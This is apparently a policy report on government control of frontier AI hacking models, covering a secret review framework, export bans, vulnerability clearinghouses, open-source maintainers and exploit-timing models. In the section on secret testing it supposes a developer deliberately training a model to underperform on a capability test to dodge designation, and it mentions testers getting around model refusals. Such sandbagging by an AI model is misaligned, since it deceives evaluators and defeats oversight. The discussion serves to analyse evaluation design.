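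### The clearinghouse for flaws

The same order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hadas Gold, 2026), a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would stop people from wasting effort on "scanning for the same vulnerabilities", and that engineers from industry and government would rank and fix what they found.

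If three banks run different models on ShedBook and all three find the missing check, then without a clearinghouse Ben gets three reports and has to work out that they describe one mistake. Gold Eagle, as the clearinghouse, should send him a single checked report with some idea of how urgent it is, but it can't make him act on it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes a body that coordinates repairs but doesn't order them, and adds that the administration hadn't specified how it would protect sensitive data.

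ABA Banking Journal's *White House announces cybersecurity clearinghouse for software patches* (2026) quotes a White House promise that frontier AI will help the programme keep "advancing faster than adversaries". In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called such promises overblown but said Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems fair, since removing duplicates saves some time for the people who check reports and write patches, though extra engineers would save more.

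The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage Gold Eagle, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle reports flaws to software makers through VINCE, a system that CERT/CC used to host at Carnegie Mellon University. On 17 September CISA replaced VINCE with a version that it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CISA can coordinate faster now that it holds the reports, but a thief would also find many unpatched flaws in one place.

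The order required the Treasury to consult the director of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, when it formed the clearinghouse. It doesn't bar intelligence agencies from using a reported flaw while the maker works on a patch. No public evidence suggests that they do, but a bank deciding whether to report a flaw would want a written ban.

### Objections to partners and the June export ban

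The White House tried to influence who got access to a model before any order gave it a role in that decision. In the spring of 2026, it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations through Glasswing. The expansion in June was larger than that, so the objection did not prevent it, but it may have delayed it or changed which organisations got access.

Export control is a much stronger tool. It lets the government bar a company from sharing certain technology with foreigners without a licence, and US law can treat showing the technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. On 12 June, ten days after the government promised in the order that there would be no licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

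Such controls are usually justified on the ground that a technology could help a foreign military or spy service, and a model that finds and exploits flaws could certainly do that. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning group that strongly criticises the administration, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate.

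Anthropic complied by turning both models off for everyone, not just foreigners. *The Captured Exception*, an online commentary on the episode, relays the company's explanation that it had no realistic way to check each user's nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't show nationality. If Ben had been using Fable 5 to check ShedBook, he would have lost access even if he was an American working in Ohio.

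Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. NSPM-11's rule against such interruptions applies only when companies or adversaries cause them, so it doesn't cover an interruption caused by the government's own order.

The government had lifted the ban by 14 July, according to Hadas Gold, so it lasted 32 days at most. That is still a long time for defenders, because their head start over attackers is only four to seven months by AISI's figures. The ban may also have kept Mythos 5 from some foreign attackers, but nobody has published evidence of how many were using it.

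The government used a softer form of control with OpenAI. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, before the voluntary framework existed, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for wide release.

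The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, because a company that has watched the government punish a rival can't freely refuse a request. The group can't prove what OpenAI would have done without the Anthropic ban, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate. But Altman's reaction shows that the company would have preferred to launch openly. The group's case also rests on the government's ability to end a model's sales worldwide overnight, and no published rule specifies what would cause it to do so again.

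The group wants Congress to keep the executive's power to restrict a dangerous model, but to limit how long a restriction can last and require disclosure and court review. Such a rule might have saved defenders some of the lost weeks, because officials would have had to define which uses worried them.

### What applied by December 2026

| Method of control | Basis | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
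| Terms of purchase | Pentagon contract language, NSPM-11 | Standing policy |
| Exclusion from contracts | Supply-chain law of 2018 | Applies to Anthropic in Pentagon work, with a rehearing request pending in late November |
| Early access | Order of 2 June | Voluntary framework complete since August, text secret |
| Choice of partners | Order of 2 June | Voluntary, no public list of partners chosen this way |
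| Export control | Export law | Ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted by mid-July, power still available |

Officials finished the framework by 1 August and briefed companies three days later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In September Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Other developers may have done the same, but neither they nor the government has to reveal whether they took part, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. They don't have to publish the results either.

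Keeping the review framework secret favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small team that plans to publish a model can't easily prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't read. It also can't tell whether declining to take part would count against it.

Several groups have tried to get the text of the AI testing framework. A coalition of left- and right-wing organisations asked for it, and Democrats in Congress pressed the White House again in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Ashley Gold, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to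 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, lists both as unresolved in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, raises the concern that organisations outside the United States may face limits on access.

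In a separate agreement of 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The accord doesn't fill the gap because it is voluntary, and Trump described it as self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its first report is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

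### Whether the government's test should be secret

A published test loses value quickly. Developers train their models on text from the internet, so the questions and answers can end up in the training data. A high score may then come from memorized answers. SWE-bench Verified had this problem.

A good hacking test may also contain information that nobody should publish. The most realistic tasks use real software with flaws that the maker hasn't fixed. If the NSA put the missing check in ShedBook into its test and then released the test, attackers could learn about the flaw. A list of the techniques that most worry the agency would also help attackers choose what to learn.

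Developers could also cheat. Suppose a model counts as covered if it solves 60 of 100 known tasks. A developer could avoid the designation by training its model to fail enough of them to score 58. It would have little reason to do this in a purely voluntary scheme, because it could decline to take part. But if refusing risks an export ban, a low score becomes a safer way to avoid government review.

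These arguments justify hiding the tasks, but give much less reason to hide how the test works. Outsiders need to know how many times the NSA ran each task, whether the model had good agent software, and how the agency set the threshold. The number of runs alone can change the result. If the threshold is 50 per cent, a model that solves a task 40 per cent of the time would reach it by luck in about 37 per cent of ten-run tests, but in only about 3 per cent of 100-run tests.

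Even open tests are hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the settings tested. The set-up mistake in the Zero Energy range, which AISI tested models on, supports his point. Readers know about that mistake because AISI published it. A similar mistake in a classified test might wrongly place a model above or below the threshold, and only people with a security clearance could notice.

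The most serious objection is that the NSA, which decides which models qualify for early access, has a reason to set the threshold low. Its deputy director has said the agency wants access to all models, and the order gives the government up to 30 days of early access to any model the NSA's director designates. The incentive has limits, because every extra model takes skilled people to test, and developers would complain, though in private, if the government called weak models dangerous.

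The agency has a similar conflict over what it learns. If its testers find a way around a model's refusals, the developer needs to know, but the NSA might want to use it. The order requires agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

Critics also worry about partisan abuse. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use it against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give a strong model to one party's national committee before an election and withhold it from the other party's. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but under the present rules it could happen without the public finding out.

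One remedy would be to have a different body do the judging. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, apparently the former CAISI under a new name, has no spying mission, but its independence is also in doubt. As of November, officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

The NSA could also let people check its conduct while keeping its test tasks secret. It could publish how many models it tested, how many it designated and how it ran the tests. Before a test, it could publish a hash of the threshold, as Anthropic does for undisclosed flaws, and then reveal the threshold a year later. Anyone could then check whether the agency had changed it for a particular company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes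 ways to strengthen the order, objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The same objection applies to the tests that decide who may use a model.

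## Which defenders get the tools and which do not

A defender can benefit from a strong AI model by using it directly or by running software that others have repaired with it. Most hospitals, charities and town councils will never get access to a restricted model, so they depend on other people's repairs. This works well for shared software that people update, but badly for custom programs and old equipment. Even defenders who get access usually have too few people to check and fix all the flaws the model finds.

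### One repair, many users

A single repair to the data-transfer program curl can spread widely. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, an October talk, curl's lead developer Stenberg (2026) says it has "many billion installations". Suppose ShedBook uses curl to fetch each tool library's opening hours from a council website. A bank with access to Mythos finds a flaw in curl and reports it. Stenberg fixes the flaw and releases a new version, Ben builds that version into ShedBook, and the libraries install his update. Ana's library is now protected from that flaw, although only the bank has used the model.

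This doesn't help with the missing check that Ana found, because that mistake is in Ben's own code. The bank doesn't run ShedBook and has no reason to search it. Any organisation with custom software is in the same position and must search the code itself or find someone willing to do it.

Old equipment poses a different problem, because a fix may exist but never reach the device. A water company's pump controller may contain a ten-year-old copy of curl, and if the manufacturer has closed, nobody will update it. The library with the unsupported version of ShedBook has the same problem. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators of critical infrastructure often run highly customised devices and struggle to test patches on them, if they can patch them at all.

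### Two military contests that published their results

Some military research is done openly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two public contests for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help.

The Cyber Grand Challenge ran from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the later contest, describes the Challenge as a controlled test that used simplified programs and a "contrived" computer design. The systems had to find, exploit and patch flaws that the organisers had planted. Since the programs existed only for the contest, the patches protected nobody directly. The public benefited later, through the tools and the people. The winning system, Mayhem, became a commercial product, and the third-placed team, Shellphish, published its code.

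The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source programs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses its design and results. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final, where their systems worked alone for about 143 hours on 53 projects. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The scoring rewarded repair more than discovery, with up to 6 points for a working patch and up to 2 for an input that triggered a flaw. Systems lost points for inaccurate submissions.

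| | AI Cyber Challenge final |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 |
| Real flaws found | 18, 25 or 27, depending on the count |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 or 12 |
| Total spending by the systems | $359,000, including $82,000 on language models |
| Cost per successful task | About $152 |

The figures for planted flaws come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which corrects an earlier count of 70. DARPA reported 18 real flaws on the day of the results, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that a security firm eventually reproduced 27 issues in curl and other projects, but that some weren't security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, for example, expect that a faulty document may stop their program with an error.

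The $152 figure is the average cost per successful task, not per patched flaw. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a correct verdict on a warning, or a report that links these. At $152 each, the $359,000 total covers about 2,360 successes, so many of them must concern the same flaws. One team's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Spread over the 54 patched flaws, 43 planted and 11 real, the total comes to about $6,600 each. A single system might have cost less, because seven teams were searching the same code, but the total also leaves out salaries and the prize money.

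The patches weren't reliable enough to install without review. Zhang and colleagues found that the two highest-scoring systems got 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong. Two simpler coding agents did worse. Experts rejected 38 to 46 per cent of their patches that had passed every automatic check. Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. In ShedBook, an agent might remove the "cancel" button from other people's bookings. A test that checks that the button is gone would pass, but anyone who typed the right web address could still cancel the booking.

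All seven teams released their systems as open source, but more than half a year later Chin, Kim and colleagues, in *OSS-CRS*, found them still "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winner, Atlantis, needed over 20 rented computers in a cloud set-up that no longer existed. Chin and colleagues built a common framework, OSS-CRS, that runs such systems locally, and used it with Atlantis to find 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took on the framework in April 2026 (Diecks, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, 2026).

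Later use has been more impressive than the final. DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to repair important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. Woeste adds that one team's system, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that maintainers have patched 36 of them, or 58 per cent. By comparison, about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported have been patched. This comparison somewhat favours FuzzingBrain, because maintainers can handle a small batch of reports much more easily than thousands.

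The contest is good evidence that a military agency can publish security research and that civilians benefit when it does. It is weaker evidence of what agencies such as the NSA could safely publish, because DARPA designed this work for civilian software from the start. Defenders also still rely on AI companies. About 94 per cent of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so an open tool may depend on a company's decision about who can use its best model.

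### Volunteer maintainers

By December 2026, open-source maintainers could get a lot of help for free. Anthropic's free scanner, for example, sends proposed fixes with its findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). Maintainers can also run the DARPA teams' tools if they have time to set them up and can pay for the language model.

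Open-source maintainers lack time. OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. Its team describes the effect of this increase in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, 43 led to a published flaw. An expert still had to read the rest, and showing that a flaw can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can.

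Stenberg says each report to curl takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. If every report to OpenSSL took four hours, nine a month would take one person about a week, while 70 would take almost two people working full time. Fixing a flaw is usually quick once somebody has confirmed it. Free scanning therefore reduces the work of finding flaws, which was already the smaller part, and adds to the work of confirming them, unless the reports arrive already checked.

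Many reports are also duplicates. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. In 2025, maintainers had mostly objected to false reports.

A model can't easily replace the maintainers' judgment, because much of what they know isn't in the code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. Mythos rated the flaw critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential to exploit it. Someone who has seen how customers run the program can spot that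 requirement, but a model that reads only the source code may miss it.

### CISA, rural hospitals and local utilities

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps hospitals, banks and power companies defend themselves. In April 2026 it had no access to Mythos Preview, although the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre did. Axios reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. One of Axios's sources said that other parts of the Defense Department besides the NSA were using Mythos.

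CISA eventually got full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, about nine weeks after Project Glasswing began, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). AISI estimates that defenders have a head start of four to seven months, so CISA had lost between a third and a half of it by then. The White House still hadn't told the agency clearly how it should use the model.

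By July, a CISA team was using Mythos to search government code, according to *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*, a Reuters story on NDTV. Two unnamed sources said it had found many flaws, but Reuters couldn't establish how serious they were. This work protects federal systems, and a hospital benefits only if it runs the same software. CISA also has fewer people to pass on what it learns. It had lost more than a third of its staff by April, and President Trump had proposed cutting up to $707 million from its next budget.

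The executive order of 2 June directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate". The only grants the White House text mentions are for applicants who develop AI to detect flaws, so the money would go to toolmakers, although a hospital would need money to pay someone to install patches.

A rural hospital may not gain much from a restricted model because it buys most of its software and usually can't see the code. Its suppliers need the model more. Cost is another obstacle. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in DARPA's 2025 final, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on tokens without noticing and find only minor bugs. Brunson has an interest in saying this because his company offers a cheaper open tool, but a small hospital couldn't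 risk even half that sum.

DARPA's teams have offered help to infrastructure operators directly, with little success. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with "fewer than five". Some operators didn't understand how the tool would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has done better by working with the US health department and medical device makers. It had to build a new system because these devices often contain only machine code, which language models read less well than source code. Hospitals that use the devices are protected without learning a new tool.

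Staffing is probably the tighter limit here too. The security company Echo surveyed more than 80 senior US security leaders in July. Thirty-seven per cent said the biggest barrier to securing their software supply chain was finding more flaws than they could fix, and only 11 per cent planned to spend next on more detection, Help Net Security reports. Organisations with senior security leaders are better staffed than a rural hospital, where one person may look after every computer.

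### Activists, independent researchers and users abroad

Human-rights groups and journalists often face attackers with far more money. Governments buy spyware that breaks into phones through zero-days. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found such an attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone and sent the evidence to Apple. Six days later Apple released a patch, which protected every iPhone owner who installed it from that flaw, including activists who had no contact with Citizen Lab.

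Restricted models can help these groups in the same indirect way. Apple was one of the first Glasswing partners, and each flaw it repairs is one that a spyware company can't use. The groups pay nothing for this, or for the iPhone's Lockdown Mode, which turns off features that attackers often exploit. But a spyware company can still break into a phone if it finds one route that Apple has missed.

Most journalists and activists would benefit more from a trained investigator than from direct access to an AI model. Any adult can apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but to use it to examine a phone that may have been hacked, a journalist might have to send messages from confidential sources to a company's servers. Somebody also has to extract the evidence and interpret it correctly, and few organisations do this for activists free of charge.

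Independent researchers are the exception to the shortage of skill because they know how to check a flaw. But the public GPT-6 Astra refuses their more advanced requests, and they can't apply for Daybreak Red on their own. They therefore get less help than employees of approved companies, who may know less.

They have alternatives. Trail of Bits published a version of its Buttercup system for individuals, and says the system found 28 flaws in the DARPA final without using any of the more expensive reasoning models. Researchers can also run an open-weight model on their own hardware. These options cost money, and the rewards that used to cover it are shrinking. Curl stopped paying for reported flaws early in 2026 after a flood of poor submissions. Google stopped accepting reports to its open-source reward programme on 1 October and will reconsider in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In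 open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Both decisions make sense for the people who read the reports, but they also drive away some of the few outsiders who could help check those reports.

Organisations outside the United States benefit from repairs to shared software as much as American ones do, since a hospital in Delhi can download the new version of curl on the same day as one in Ohio. Their direct access to American models is less certain. Since the export ban in June, a foreign organisation that relies on one of these models has had to plan for losing it suddenly.

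A lack of trust limited India's CERT-In more than a lack of staff, because it was reluctant to send government data abroad. An open-weight model lets the user keep data at home, and nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, but it will usually be some months behind the best closed models. Foreign governments also have to search their own custom software for vulnerabilities, because an American partner is unlikely to do it for them.

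### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Example and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised access | Up to $100 million in Glasswing credits | Adds reports faster than people can check them |
| Shared scanning | GitHub and Microsoft's pilot, mostly reviewers' time | Covers few projects and collects unpatched flaws in one place |
| Open tools | $30.5 million in prizes for DARPA's AI contest, plus model fees for each user | Needs skill to set up, and attackers can use the tools too |
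| Funded maintainers | About $102 million a year for one engineer on each of 680 projects | Needs new money every year, and suitable people are scarce |

The last figure is based on an assumed cost of $150,000 per engineer and the number of projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November. It is close to the value of the Glasswing credits, so the same sum could have paid for a full-time engineer at each of those projects for a year. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because credits cost a company less than their list price, while salaries must be paid in full. Some small projects also wouldn't need a full-time engineer.

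Subsidised access suits organisations that have security staff but can't afford the model, such as a mid-sized software supplier. More scanning is close to useless for a volunteer who already has 70 unread reports. The subsidy also ends when the credits run out, but new code still needs checking.

Shared scanning deals with the backlog better because someone other than the maintainers sorts the findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. That is still about 16 reports per project, and hundreds of thousands of other projects would have to wait their turn. The federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, aims to do similar sorting on a larger scale. Industry announced at least five more programmes within about two months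 in 2026, and unless they share their results, maintainers could receive reports of the same flaw from several of them.

Access to open tools is the hardest to revoke. A hospital supplier in any country is free to run them without an invitation, and researchers can check how they work. Criminals can also use and study them, although the AI contest's scoring encouraged teams to build systems better at proving and repairing flaws than at carrying out a whole attack. The larger problem so far is that few people outside the teams have managed to run the systems.

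Funding maintainers addresses the shortage most directly, because a paid engineer can check reports from every source and write the patch. It is also the hardest option to arrange, since companies benefit from a free library whether or not they contribute, and each has a reason to let the others pay. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) relays a warning from computer scientists that many projects lack reliable funding while AI coding tools give their maintainers more code to review. Even with funding, a new engineer may need months to learn a program that one volunteer has maintained for twenty years.

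For widely used libraries, the next dollar is probably best spent on a paid maintainer, supported by a service that checks AI findings before sending them on. Owners of custom software need subsidised access or an open tool, because nobody else will search their code for flaws. None of the four remedies can repair the pump controller whose manufacturer has closed. The water company has to disconnect it from the internet or replace it, and needs money and staff for either.

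## How secrecy and access change the balance of power

Governments, like hospitals and charities, can run short of defensive tools when others control the strongest models, but governments also have rivals to contend with. AI gives rival states a reason to use the software flaws they have kept secret sooner. It also makes America's allies depend on a few American companies and the export rules that bind them. These companies now make decisions that affect national defence, although the US government can overrule them overnight.

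### When to use a secret exploit

Suppose an intelligence agency has an exploit for the missing check in ShedBook, which a foreign ministry uses to book its lorries. If the agency uses the exploit today, the ministry may notice and close the gap. If it waits for a crisis, Ben may have fixed the mistake by then. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a formula for this choice.

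They describe an exploit by two probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the agency uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the agency leaves it alone. The stakes, *s*, are what the agency would gain by using it at a given moment. The agency knows today's stakes and can estimate how often higher ones occur, but not when. It therefore picks a threshold, *T*, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. The value of the exploit is then:

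*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *G*(*T*) is the average gain when they do. The discount *w* is 0.9 here, so a gain next year is worth 90% as much as the same gain today.

In the paper's example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and using the exploit halves its chance of survival. If persistence (the chance that an unused exploit survives) is 0.8 and stealth (the chance that a used one survives) is 0.4, the agency does best by using the exploit only when the stakes are at least 3. This happens in four years out of six on average, with an average gain of 4.5, and the exploit is worth 5.77. If persistence is only 0.2, the agency does best by using the exploit whatever the stakes, and the exploit is worth 3.85.

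The threshold moves because each use reduces the exploit's future value to the agency. The formula gives this loss as *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, and the agency should use the exploit whenever the stakes exceed that loss.

| Persistence | Value of the exploit | Cost of using it | Lowest stakes worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.77 | 2.08 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4.52 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.85 | 0.35 | 1 |

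If AI helps more people find the same flaws, an exploit's persistence falls, meaning that an unused exploit is less likely to still work later. The exploit loses value, and the agency has less reason to save it. This effect is larger when a few events matter far more than the rest. With stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the lowest stakes at which the agency should use the exploit fall from 8 to 2 as persistence drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market in zero-days to have the same effect, because more searching makes each flaw less likely to stay usable.

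The two researchers tested the model on Stuxnet, the attack that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, so it had low persistence, but its makers disguised it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The model predicts early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early. This is a weak test because the researchers estimated the probabilities after they knew the outcome.

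AI could also encourage attackers to wait. If defenders use it to watch their networks, they will catch more intrusions. That lowers stealth, so an attacker is more likely to lose a capability by using it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, cutting stealth from 0.7 to 0.1 raises the best threshold for use from 1 to 3.

The model also has only one decision-maker, whereas in a real crisis each side may fear that the other will act first. And it ignores the possibility of replacing a lost flaw with a new one. An agency that can find a new flaw whenever it needs one may use its existing flaw more freely, because losing it matters less. But the agency also has little reason to rush to use the flaw before somebody patches it.

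Evidence from 2026 is consistent with the prediction of shorter lives for secret flaws, but does not prove it. IAPS cites data showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Those figures show how fast attackers exploit public flaws, while persistence concerns flaws that one side still keeps secret. The duplicate reports reaching Linux are closer to the data required for the model, but nobody has turned them into a yearly rate.

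The pressure to use an exploit early also depends on the target. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15 per cent of 150 industrial operators installed patches at least monthly. An exploit for a pump controller may therefore work long after the manufacturer fixes the flaw. Attackers have the most reason to act early against browsers, phones and cloud services, which their makers can update in days.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

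Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, a program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random and defenders find *D*, so the attackers can expect to have this many that the defenders missed:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*. Suppose ShedBook has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attackers have 9 usable flaws on average. If each finds 50, they have 25. If each finds 90, they have 9 again, and if each finds all 100, they have none. More searching by both sides helps the attackers until each side has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defenders.

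The model assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought the short-term effect of automated searching was uncertain. In the long run, they expected it to favour defenders if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

The model also assumes that a flaw stops being useful as soon as a defender finds it. This assumption fits 2026 badly, because repair is so slow. Let *r* be the share of discovered flaws that the defenders actually fix. The attackers' expected total becomes:

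*A* × (*N* − *rD*) / *N*

By November, Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. If *r*, the share of defenders' finds that get patched, is one-eighth, and each side finds 90 of ShedBook's 100 flaws, attackers are left with about 80 usable flaws, compared with 9 if every flaw the defenders found were patched. If *r* stays below one-half, the turning point never comes, and more searching by both sides keeps giving attackers more usable flaws until they have found everything.

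That share will probably rise, and it varies widely between projects. Mozilla fixed every flaw it reported finding in one version of Firefox, so a browser could reach the point where more searching helps defenders more than attackers. A software library maintained by one overworked volunteer probably can't reach that point unless someone helps with the repairs.

State secrecy directly changes the balance between attackers and defenders, because a flaw adds to the defenders' total if the NSA discloses it and to the attackers' total if the NSA keeps it secret.

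Scholars disagree about how an attacker's advantage affects peace. As Garfinkel and Dafoe recount, Robert Jervis argued that easy attack makes states feel more threatened and more willing to strike first, while Erik Gartzke suggested that an advantage for attackers in cyberspace could help to defend physical territory. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* offers a third view, based on a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In this model, the states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires large arsenals and any war is also large. A bigger advantage makes war more likely but shorter and cheaper. The model covers armed conflict in general, so it applies only loosely to hacking.

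### How China collects flaws

Since September 2021, China has required companies that sell network products there to report any flaw in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. The government therefore learns of flaws it didn't have to find itself, often before they are fixed, because few companies can write and test a patch that quickly. The rule also forbids people to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker.

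The United States has no general law of this kind. Its equities process covers flaws the government already knows about and doesn't require companies to report new ones.

IAPS describes the Chinese arrangement as a pipeline that takes new flaws to the state, which either passes them to developers or keeps them for attacks. In a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares its reports with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. One year's increase could have other causes, but the rule clearly gives the state the opportunity to use newly reported flaws in attacks.

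Chinese officials seem to expect early notice even of flaws in other people's software. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the Log4j flaw, which put millions of systems at risk, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the program. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well. In 2025 Microsoft stopped sending early exploit code to firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government.

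AI should increase the number of flaws reported to the ministry under the 48-hour rule. If a Chinese company uses a strong model to find 300 flaws in its own products, it must report them all to the ministry, probably before it has fixed many of them. A foreign company with sales in China may have to do the same if an American model finds flaws in its code. The ministry would have to sort the reports, as maintainers do, but it needs only a few good flaws for spying, while a defender has to fix all the dangerous ones.

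Private contractors do some of China's hacking. In February 2024, documents leaked from i-Soon, a Shanghai company whose customers included police and intelligence agencies. A year later, US prosecutors indicted eight of its employees, alleging that i-Soon charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Being paid per account gives a contractor a strong reason to automate the work.

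Chinese commercial laboratories such as DeepSeek release the weights of many of their models, so China's military can download them. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the military had adapted Llama, an American open-weight model, for military use, and in 2025 it found military purchasing notices that mentioned DeepSeek. These documents show interest and research, but not a working hacking system. IAPS relays a warning that China's cyber ranges, where its hackers practise attacking critical infrastructure, could also supply training data for models. Few American companies have such data.

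Nobody has published a reliable measure of how close China is to the best American models. IAPS forecast that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) reports that Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, thinks China may be closer than many US policymakers hope. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls a Chinese equal of the newer Mythos 5 unlikely in the near term, but cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 does.

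### The GTG-1002 campaign

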